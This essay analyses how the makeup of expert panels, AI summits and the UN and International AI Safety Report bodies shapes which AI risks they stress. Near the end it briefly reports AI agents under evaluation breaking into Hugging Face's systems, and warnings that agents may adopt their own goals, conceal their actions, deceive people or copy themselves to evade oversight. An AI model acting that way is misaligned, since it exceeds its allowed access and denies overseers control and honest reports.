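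If both groups put risk r above risk s, no division of the seats will reverse the order. A group that scores everything a point higher than its colleagues also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it raises every risk equally. This holds only if everyone scores every risk. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts skipped risks outside their expertise, so 120 people were eligible to rate dangerous capabilities and only 68 to rate competitive dynamics. If a generally pessimistic group scores one risk and skips another, the risk it scores will rise in the ranking.

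### How many safety researchers would change the verdict?

Field's average ratings for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated can go directly into the formula. They were 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff, with 3 as the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing. The average for the whole sample was 3.13, slightly above the midpoint, but two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 9 percent were safety researchers.

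A panel with equal numbers from the three groups would average 2.80. If safety researchers held half the seats and the other two groups a quarter each, the average would be about 2.50. The panel would go from mild agreement to mild disagreement without anyone changing their mind. On a panel of twelve, with the other seats split as evenly as possible between academics and industry staff, the average would be 3.11 with two safety researchers and just below 3 with three.

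These figures are very uncertain because the safety researchers' average comes from only about seven people. If one more had replied and strongly agreed that the risks were overstated, their average would have risen to 2.00. The panel of twelve would then have needed a fourth safety researcher to cross the midpoint.

On five of Field's nine statements, all three groups' averages were on the same side of the midpoint, so no mix of the groups would move the overall average across it. Whatever the mix, a panel whose members matched their groups' averages would agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and would reject the claim that safety work often wastes time. The mix could change the verdict on the other four statements: the one about overstated risks, and the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AI systems will be tools without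 goals of their own, and that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI.

### How firm is the Delphi study's top five?

Each severity score in the Delphi study is an average of the experts' scores, and each expert's score is itself an average over five levels of harm, weighted by how likely the expert thought each level was. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an explanation by the research group that ran the study, gives the example of a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm (1 point), 30 percent minor (2), 30 percent substantial (3), 15 percent severe (4) and 5 percent catastrophic (5). Its expected severity is 2.55.

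This calculation can give the same score to risks that a government might treat very differently. An expert who is certain that a risk will do substantial harm gives it a 3, and so does one who sees equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. Ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe would separate these two cases.

The top five risks by severity, assuming no further precautions, come in a different order when ranked by the chance of catastrophe:

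| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

A confidence interval is roughly the range where the average could plausibly fall if the researchers surveyed many more experts of the same kind. All five intervals include a 17.5 percent chance, so the order of most of these risks could easily be luck. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two risks are equal. The 8.7-percentage-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

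The severity order is even easier to change. Dangerous capabilities now leads false information by 0.05 points. If a new group of experts rated false information half a point above dangerous capabilities, it would need about 9 percent of the seats to erase that lead (0.05/0.55).

Three of the five risks seem to have a more secure place near the top. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and concentration of power were also among the five risks that experts most often named as top concerns. When experts assumed pragmatic precautions, their estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent for all three but fell to 7 percent for competitive dynamics.

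However, these results all come from the same pool of experts. The confidence intervals measure how much the averages might vary among similar people, and don't show how a pool with more economists or more Africans would have answered. Saeri and colleagues suggest that re-weighted sampling could make a future study more representative. Re-weighting the existing answers would be easier but much less reliable. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's population, so weighting its experts to match would make each of the study's two known African experts count for nearly a tenth of the panel.

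### Five rules applied to one panel

Averaging is only one possible rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out, it is easy to find cases in which different voting methods pick different winners from the same inputs. Imagine a panel of five people who score five risks from 1 to 10:

| Risk | Safety researcher A | Safety researcher B | Economist | Union official | Civil rights lawyer |
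|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Bioweapons | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fraud | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Job loss | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Discrimination | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

If the panel wants a list of up to three priorities, each of these rules produces a different one:

| Rule | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Highest mean score | Loss of control (6.0), fraud (5.6), job loss (5.2) |
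| Highest median score | Job loss (7), fraud (6), discrimination (5) |
| Each member votes for three risks | Fraud (5 votes), job loss and discrimination (3 each) |
| Unanimity, if members block any risk they score below 5 | Fraud |
| Safety researcher A, as chair, decides | Loss of control, bioweapons, fraud |

Loss of control comes first under the mean because two members feel very strongly about it. It doesn't make the list under the median, the middle of the five scores, because the other three members score it low. Fraud wins the vote although it is nobody's first choice. The vote records only each member's top three risks, so a risk scored 10 and one scored 5 can count equally.

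The rules also respond differently to a change of members. If another economist with the same scores as the existing economist replaced safety researcher B, loss of control would fall from first place to fourth under the mean, but the median, the vote and unanimity would produce the same lists as before. If a third safety researcher with the same scores as A replaced the union official, the median score for job loss would drop from 7 to 2, moving job loss from first place to last.

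On a panel of two groups, each with members who think alike, the tipping point under the median is half the seats, however strongly either group feels. It is also half under a vote if one group names r but not s and the other names s but not r. An appointer who wants to give a passionate minority some influence should therefore prefer the mean, and one who worries about exaggeration should prefer the median or a vote.

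The median can also produce odd results when opinions are more spread out. Suppose five members score risk r at 2, 3, 5, 9 and 10 and, in the same order, score risk s at 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9. Four of the five consider r more serious, but s has the higher median.

Merging two categories can also change the result of a vote. In the Delphi study, 22.1 percent of experts chose large-scale disinformation as a top concern and 21.6 percent chose the loss of a shared picture of reality. If these had been one category, between 22 and 44 percent of the experts would have named it, depending on how many had chosen both. It might have overtaken weapons and cyberattacks, which came first with 26.8 percent.

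### Why unanimity favors vague wording

Under unanimity, a single member can keep a risk off the list. If nobody changes their mind, adding a member can shorten the list of risks that everyone accepts but can never lengthen it. A broader panel may therefore produce a shorter list, even though its members know about more risks.

Large groups also find it harder to agree on a precise sentence. Suppose each member has a 10 percent chance of objecting to it, independently of the others. A panel of five would accept the sentence 59 percent of the time, and a panel of twelve only 28 percent. The drafter therefore has a strong incentive to find wording that fewer members would reject.

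One way to do this is to make a weaker claim. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks government delegates to approve its summaries line by line. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* relates the climate scientist Michael Mann's account of how scientists and delegates from major oil-exporting countries spent two days arguing over whether the 1995 report should call human influence on the climate "appreciable". They settled on "discernible". Anyone who thinks the influence is appreciable must also think it is discernible, but someone can accept that the influence is detectable without agreeing that it is large.

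Drafters can also choose words that members interpret differently. All five members of the imaginary panel might accept "AI systems acting against people's interests" as the top priority. The safety researchers would be thinking of a system that resists being shut down, while the lawyer would be thinking of hiring software that rejects Black applicants. Everyone could sign without conceding anything, but a minister who could fund only one program would not know which to choose.

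Requiring unanimity doesn't always remove specific claims. *Changing climate change* describes how, in 2013, large developing countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a reference to cumulative carbon emissions in another IPCC summary. The reference supported the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping warming below a given level. The scientists had heard about these objections in advance and prepared for them. Delegates did approve the carbon budget, though it was reportedly the last part of the summary they approved.

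Members who can block each other may also trade support. The union official could accept bioweapons as a priority if the safety researchers accept job loss, and after a few such deals the panel might list all five risks without ranking them. The list would be less vague, but it would not help the minister choose between the risks any better. Still, unanimity can have benefits that a better ranking would not replace. For example, women in small minorities received a fairer share of speaking time under it.

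### When the chair writes the text

Members may score or debate the risks together but let the chair write the report. The *ESSKA consensus initiative* sets out such a procedure for a European society of knee surgeons and sports doctors. The chairs of a steering group draft the final document, the group validates it, and a separate group checks that it is readable and suits different countries.

This gives a chair more power when members can't amend the draft and must choose between accepting it and having no text. The economist on the imaginary panel might then accept safety researcher A's list, despite thinking job loss more serious than anything on it, because a report on loss of control, bioweapons and fraud seems better than none. If a majority could amend the list, the economist, the union official and the lawyer would probably replace bioweapons with job loss.

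With no amendments, changing the chair could matter more than changing several ordinary members. If the lawyer chaired the same five people, the list would be discrimination, job loss and fraud. The panel's makeup would be the same, so a count of its members by profession could not explain the difference.

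## Did the guest lists of the AI summits shape their agendas?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, each with different guests and priorities. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In New Delhi in February 2026, the EU and 26 of those 28 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". Attendance grew from about 100 people at Bletchley Park to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi.

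The different guests could explain this change, but the hosts changed too. A summit's host resembles both an appointer and a chair, because it usually chooses the guests, proposes the subjects and leads the drafting of the joint statement. Governments that dislike the final text can refuse to sign it, but they can't stop others from signing.

### Bletchley Park and the case for a small meeting

British officials chose the subject of the first summit before they settled the guest list. On September 4, 2023, as it was beginning formal talks with other countries and AI companies, the UK government announced that the summit would focus on risks from the most powerful AI systems and published five objectives. Officials had consulted some outsiders by then, including civil society groups at a roundtable the week before.

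*Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) limited the summit's focus to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as AI-aided biological attacks and cyberattacks, and loss of control. The organizers acknowledged that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation could also do harm. But they argued that national governments and existing international forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better placed to deal with these, and that the summit should not duplicate their work.

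The organizers also argued that only a small group could have a focused discussion, so they limited the event to around 100 people. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the main planners, gave the size of the venue as another reason. Everyone else could contribute through four earlier events with bodies such as the Royal Society, or ask the organizers questions on social media. The organizers wanted guests "who have already done thinking in this area". People who had already thought about frontier AI were probably more likely than others to consider its risks urgent, so the choice of subject also affected the choice of guests.

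More than 100 organizations objected in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak two days before the summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reports that the signatories included Amnesty International and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. They complained that the summit marginalized the people most affected by AI and focused too much on remote risks, while the companies that built frontier systems helped write the rules. They wanted the summit to address firings by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, police surveillance and the growing power of a few companies.

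The official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), supports only part of this complaint. Academia and civil society were the largest category, with 46 of the 120 governments and organizations listed. These 46 groups included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the AI Now Institute, which had signed the letter. But the list contains no trade union. Companies also had direct access to national leaders, which most other guests probably did not have. On the second day, ten AI companies joined the leaders of ten countries and the EU for a session on safety testing.

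### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together in May 2024. They kept safety as a main theme but added innovation and inclusivity, which covered subjects like developing countries' access to AI. *AI Seoul Summit* (UK government, 2024) lists the participants in the same categories as the Bletchley list, so we can compare the two:

| Summit | Governments | Industry | Academia and civil society | Multilateral organizations |
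|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 27 (23%) | 40 (33%) | 46 (38%) | 7 (6%) |
| Seoul | 20 (40%) | 18 (36%) | 9 (18%) | 3 (6%) |

The share of academic and civil society organizations fell by more than half, yet the agenda moved closer to what many of the 2023 critics had wanted. If those organizations had been the main source of pressure for a broader agenda, the agenda should have narrowed. However, the lists count organizations, not people, and the Seoul list is an imperfect record of who took part in the negotiations. It omits eight countries that endorsed the ministers' statement and includes China, which did not.

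France renamed the third summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* lists its five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI (which included safety) and global governance. More than 1,000 people attended. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private investment in French AI.

Safety specialists went to Paris but had little place on the main program. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how participating organizations hastily arranged presentations in hotels around the city on security threats and companies' safety plans. The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was discussed in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the summit series to stay focused on frontier AI, but he also noticed that speakers in Paris said little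 about present harms.

India's aims for the fourth summit were broader still. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organizers, gave three in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026): using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. The public could attend, and Alanoca and Okolo report attendance of 600,000 in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026).

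Many of the groups that gained entry still complained that they had little influence. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) credit the organizers with setting up working groups and including civil society sessions in the official program, but found little connection between those sessions and the governments' decisions. Civil society groups could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressed heads of state and company executives. Alanoca and Okolo add that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

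Open attendance did not mean an equal share of the program. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, analyzed the 793 public events and found that government bodies had helped organize about 40 percent, and companies and industry associations another 35 percent. Gupta, who runs an Indian digital rights group, also found that words like "discrimination", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the most prominent sessions.

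The visitors also came too late to change the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated February 10, matches almost word for word the text that governments endorsed on February 19. Hundreds of thousands of people arrived after the summit opened on February 16, when negotiators had practically finished. Members of the working groups that met earlier had a better chance to influence the text. Three days before the Paris summit opened, EU delegations had likewise received a statement "to be adopted."

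### Counting the words

CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, reported that the Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". A count of the main texts confirms this. It includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but leaves out titles and headings:

| Text | Endorsed by | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | 3 |
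| Seoul, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 20 | 5 |
| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| New Delhi | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Delhi declaration is longer than the one the leaders issued in Seoul, so the length of the texts doesn't explain the zeros. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the Delhi declaration, once in the Paris statement, and never in the three earlier texts.

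The specific risks changed along with the vocabulary. In *The Bletchley Declaration* (UK government, 2023), governments said they were especially concerned about misuse and loss of control in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They also called fairness, bias, privacy and human rights critically important issues, but the work they agreed to do was on frontier AI.

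The leaders in Seoul referred only to a broad range of risks. The next day, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), their ministers warned that AI models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also encouraged developers to consider their use of energy and other resources.

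The only danger that governments called a risk in Paris was to "information integrity", roughly whether people can trust what they read and see. But the Paris agenda was broader than the word count suggests. The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), also covers jobs, market concentration and AI's energy use, none of which the Bletchley Declaration names as a risk. Governments now described most of these subjects as goals. For example, they wrote of encouraging uses of AI that would improve the future of work, but did not warn that AI might eliminate jobs.

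In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), governments recognized AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and referred vaguely to "potential security aspects", but did not mention bias, privacy or human rights. Critics of the 2023 summit had wanted more seats so that such present harms would get more attention. Yet governments had mentioned all three at that summit, which about 100 people attended, compared with 600,000 in New Delhi.

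### Guests, hosts or elections?

Each host announced a direction well in advance, which suggests that the guests were not responsible for the shift from catastrophic risks to investment and access. If they were, the agenda should have changed after new people joined the discussions. Britain published its objectives as it began talks with other countries. The leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France nearly nine months before it took place, according to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Gupta reports that in Paris, a year before the Delhi summit opened, Modi announced its goals.

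This timing fits the second explanation, that each host decided the scope before sending invitations. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop with organizers of the earlier summits, similarly concludes that each summit's main focus largely followed the host's national priorities. Seoul also fits this explanation, since Britain was a host again and the ministers' statement was at least as detailed about catastrophic risks as the Bletchley Declaration.

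The number of governments that had to agree may still have affected the wording, since the later declarations had more signatories and vaguer warnings. But in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on more specific warnings than the leaders of ten countries and the EU had the day before. The leaders may have left the details to their ministers, but a large group evidently could agree to name bioweapons and loss of control.

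The third explanation is that changes of government were the main cause, in which case the agenda should have changed soon after an election. Donald Trump returned to the White House on January 20, 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. That was too late to explain why France had renamed the summit and broadened its agenda, but early enough to affect the final statement. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety and criticized countries that wanted regulation he considered burdensome.

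Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on leaving existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations out of the statement. The published version omits existential risk but covers the other two. If the report was right, France accepted at most one of the three demands. The United States refused to sign. A draft from before the American election would help show whether France had ever intended to mention existential risk.

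Britain had also changed government, in July 2024, and it too refused to sign. But it said the text was too unclear about global governance and did too little on national security, so the new government didn't seem to want fewer warnings. A year later, though, it signed the Delhi declaration, which had even less about security threats.

The Delhi text comes closer to the reported American demands. It refers to energy and natural resources but not to existential risk or the United Nations, and the United States signed it. The organizers had a working group called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's corresponding heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". India may have dropped "safe" to keep American support, but it is unclear who asked for the change.

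Some organizers may also have come to believe the danger was smaller. Singh told Transformer that safety was still under discussion but that "the worst has not come true" since Bletchley. Events gave little reason for reassurance, however. Transformer reported that, shortly before, Anthropic and OpenAI had said their newest models might pose serious risks.

The hosts' choices best explain why the agenda broadened, and American policy probably helps explain why catastrophic risks disappeared from the declarations. The guest lists explain less, but four summits are too few to separate these influences cleanly, especially since the two best-attended ones both came after the American election. Guests may also have had some influence through early consultations, before the hosts announced their plans.

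### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. The Swiss Federal Council set the summit's direction ten months ahead in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the summit's focus and recruit prominent participants. The government says sponsors will not influence the agenda.

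Under the Swiss plan, outsiders can contribute earlier than most visitors to Delhi could. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can join consultations in the months before the summit, and the plan leaves room for new developments. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes how two Swiss groups also organized a roundtable and collected 55 written submissions to help the planners.

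The host has also named some present harms. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, called on governments to recognize the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). None of these appears in the two priorities announced the following month.

The Geneva summit could therefore help distinguish between the three explanations. If the host's choice of scope matters most, the declaration should stay close to the August priorities. If guests have real influence, it should include subjects that the consultations raised and the August plan omitted. If American policy is decisive, the word "safe" may disappear during drafting. Seeing successive drafts would make the test much stronger, because observers could tell when each subject was added or removed.

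### Proposals for choosing guests and setting the agenda

Velasco and colleagues want to make the summit series less dependent on each host. They compare four ways of choosing participants: the host decides, a fixed group of countries meets set criteria, a core group attends with the host's guests, or any country may attend. They think small groups reach concrete agreements more easily, while large ones have more legitimacy but risk weaker results. They point to Seoul, where companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety.

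They propose splitting the summit into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI, which they define much as others define frontier AI. Its members would be countries that met criteria such as strong AI capabilities or concentrations of expert talent, and leading AI companies would join as participants or observers. A committee of these members would set the track's agenda and keep a multiyear plan, so a new host could not easily drop catastrophic risks. The second track would be open to more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest, and the host would set its agenda.

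The criteria would largely determine who decides which frontier risks matter. Velasco and colleagues suggest 15 countries and the EU as possible members of the first track. None of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. Two of the memo's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which would probably qualify for a seat, though not every contributor agreed with every recommendation.

Velasco defended the smaller group more bluntly to Transformer, asking why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that develops little AI. This is a good reason to keep some technical talks small, but a weaker one for letting the same countries decide which risks deserve attention, because people elsewhere could also suffer from a bioweapon or an AI system beyond human control.

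Hickok and colleagues propose almost the opposite arrangement, in which governments, companies and civil society groups join the same discussions, with a clear procedure for turning outside contributions into decisions. They also want a coordinating body to track whether governments keep their promises. Alanoca and Okolo would give civil society groups a part in designing the agenda and help people who could not otherwise afford to travel to Geneva. The AI Now Institute asks whether campaigners should spend time on the summits at all, when they may have more influence on national and local decisions.

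Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, thinks that combining extreme risks, social harms and economic growth in one meeting would worsen tensions between the people who care most about each, and produce weak agreements on all of them. Separate meetings might well make more progress on each subject, but then nobody at the summit would have to decide whether loss of control deserves more money and attention than job loss or discrimination. Velasco and colleagues partly make that decision in advance by recommending that governments concentrate their political effort on the first track.

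## Do scientific panels on AI with different members report different risks?

Two international bodies now assess much of the same AI research for governments. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, covers general-purpose AI, or models that can do many kinds of tasks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, covers all non-military AI. Both published assessments in 2026, about five months apart.

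Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about catastrophic risks, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. If both bodies stress the same risk, Bengio's influence may be the reason, which limits the comparison.

### Who sits on each body

The British government chose Bengio to chair the Safety Report. The technology minister, Michelle Donelan, said in a UK government press release that she had commissioned him. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that his task was to synthesize the evidence on the safety of current and future general-purpose AI. A team of writers drafts the text, and advisers nominated by governments comment on it.

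The UN panel's 40 members are themselves responsible for its report. The UN Secretary-General drew up a shortlist, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years. The two bodies differ in several other ways:

| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Countries | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN may each nominate an adviser | Members come from 37 countries |
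| African countries | 3 | 8 |
| Main employers | Governments and public agencies (advisers) | Universities and research institutes |
| Disciplines | Computing, science advice, digital policy, some law (advisers) | About three-quarters computing and AI |

The Safety Report's advisers have closer ties to governments than the UN panel's members do. About 20 of the 31 advisers named on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page in July 2025 worked for national governments, public agencies or international organizations. Two worked for companies, and two held legal posts. But they only advise the chair, so their jobs are weaker evidence about the text than the UN panel members' jobs are.

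*Panel Members*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists a philosopher, a former chief economist, a physician and a scholar of children's rights. Four members work for large American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce), and another is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. No biography mentions legal training or practice, or a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

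Other people besides Bengio link the two bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, advised the Safety Report and sits on the UN panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, advised the Safety Report as the UN's nominee.

### Two lists of risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, has sections on eight risks in three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) used a looser structure in its preliminary report that July, with eight main findings followed by chapters on seven domains, such as the economy and human rights. The main risks line up like this:

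| Risk | Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own section | Covered at length |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Brief, mainly as a gap in the evidence |
| Fraud, sexual deepfakes and other criminal content | Own section | Covered, with stress on women and children |
| Manipulation and false information | Own section | A main finding |
| Unreliable answers | Own section | Covered |
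| Loss of control | Own section | Part of a main finding on AI agents |
| Job loss | Own section | Part of the economics chapter |
| Overreliance and emotional dependence | Own section | Covered, including deaths linked to chatbots |
| Discrimination | No section | Part of a main finding on human rights |
| Privacy and surveillance | No section | Part of the same finding |
| Children's rights | No section | Part of the same finding |
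| Concentration of power | No section | Part of a main finding on the few firms that build frontier AI |
| Exclusion of languages and cultures | No section | Part of a main finding on inequality |
| Environmental harm | No section | Covered |

Every risk with its own section in the Safety Report appears somewhere in the UN document, but six of the UN panel's subjects have no section in the Safety Report. The broader UN panel therefore added present harms without dropping catastrophic risks. Neither body ranked its risks, though the UN panel wrote that it was focusing on "some of the most pressing ones," so the comparison can show differences only in agenda and framing.

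The clearest difference in framing is that the Safety Report sorts risks by how they arise, while the UN panel repeatedly emphasized who is harmed. The panel reported that images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had been turned into sexual deepfakes. It also described machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Sorted by how it arises, this error would be an example of unreliability, but the UN panel presented it as evidence that AI developers neglect most languages.

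### How much comes from the mandate?

The Safety Report's coverage changed between editions, though both had Bengio as chair and advisers from governments. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, market concentration and the environment. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped those sections.

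Four of the six gaps between the two bodies' lists would mostly close if we compared the UN document with the 2025 edition. That edition came from the same sort of body, under the same chair, but had a broader scope and a much broader list. The remaining gaps are children's rights and the exclusion of languages and cultures, and the second overlaps with a 2025 section on the global divide in AI research. Some contributors changed between editions, but a change of scope is the simpler explanation for dropping so many subjects at once.

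The UN panel's thin coverage of biological weapons may also come from its mandate. The General Assembly limited the panel's work to the non-military domain, and the panel concluded that some risks from chemical and biological technologies fell outside its remit. It also said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about malicious use by non-state actors. None of the members' biographies mentions biosecurity, so a lack of specialists could also explain the thin coverage.

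The mandate also limits what the panel can say about remedies. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with confronting AI concentration more directly than earlier UN documents did, but faults it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. The General Assembly had asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, a restriction that would have applied to a panel with different members too.

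### Traces of individual members

The preliminary report's references are more direct evidence of what members contributed. The panel supported its finding on neglected languages with five citations of a paper co-written by one of its members, Anna Korhonen. It also cited work on African languages by another member, Tuka Alhanai. It took its explanation of why chatbots write fluent falsehoods, including a diagram, from an article co-written by a third member, Bernhard Schölkopf.

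Bengio's influence is visible in the same way. The UN panel cited the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, including for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have to either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it is too late. The dilemma appears in the executive summary and is one of the main ways the panel framed the subject. The two documents are therefore not independent assessments, and their agreement on the dilemma adds little support for it.

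Panel members cited their own work, which makes it likely that they affected which evidence the panel used and how it explained some of the risks. This doesn't prove that a panel with different members would have missed a subject. Many researchers have written about AI's weakness in small languages, for example, and a different panel could have cited them.

Members also stressed different parts of the same document in public. At the launch, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". A few days later in Geneva, Sonia Livingstone, a children's rights scholar, spoke about sexual deepfakes of children (Johnson,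 2026, *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*). All three had the same mandate and evidence. Their emphasis followed their professions, much as doctors on medical panels favored the treatments they knew, although organizers may also have asked each of them to speak about their own field.

The panel covered subjects on which it had few specialists. It has one former chief economist and no member whose biography mentions labor research, yet it devoted a chapter to productivity, wages and jobs. Members can read outside their fields, and UN staff may have helped. The panel named nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including two from the human rights office and three from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It didn't publish who drafted which passage, so staff could have contributed some of the emphasis on human rights.

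### Did the panel put catastrophic risks first?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the UN panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. They noted that these priorities match the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel.

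The document as a whole doesn't support this very well. Of the eight main findings, one is about how hard it is to measure fast-growing capabilities and one is about AI agents, which can act with little supervision. The other six cover the small number of frontier developers, unequal outcomes, unequal capacity, the conditions that make AI useful, false information and human rights. The main text uses the word "catastrophic" twice and "children" more than a dozen times.

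The criticism fits the publicity better than the report itself. On its website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the central warning of its *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran a Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). A minister who read only the news would have come away with different priorities from one who read all eight of the report's findings.

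Tucker and colleagues' stronger point is that the panel did not explain how it selected its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a risk is prominent because members judged it serious or because of who the members were. The panel reported a "broad consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point. But it did not record who disagreed about what, so readers also cannot tell whether an objection led the panel to remove a sentence.

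### The first thematic brief

The panel may also publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. In July it listed likely subjects, including the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The list did not include loss of control, although the panel allowed for other issues that might arise.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first brief, which it announced on September 21, 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones. It was also concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

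At the summits, a host dictated the choice, but neither a host nor the mandate dictated the panel's. The panel, whose members came from 37 countries and included a journalist and a children's rights scholar, could have started with child safety or the environment, but it chose loss of control. A broad membership therefore does not always move attention toward present harms.

This is still only one choice of topic, and Bengio's position makes it weaker evidence. The panel has not published who proposed the topic or whether anyone objected. The incident also made loss of control seem less like a future risk, so members who usually care most about present harms may have seen it as a present harm. A broad panel might have been much less willing to choose the topic a year earlier. The next annual report, due before a UN meeting in May 2027, should show whether the panel keeps giving loss of control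 this much attention once the incident is no longer news.

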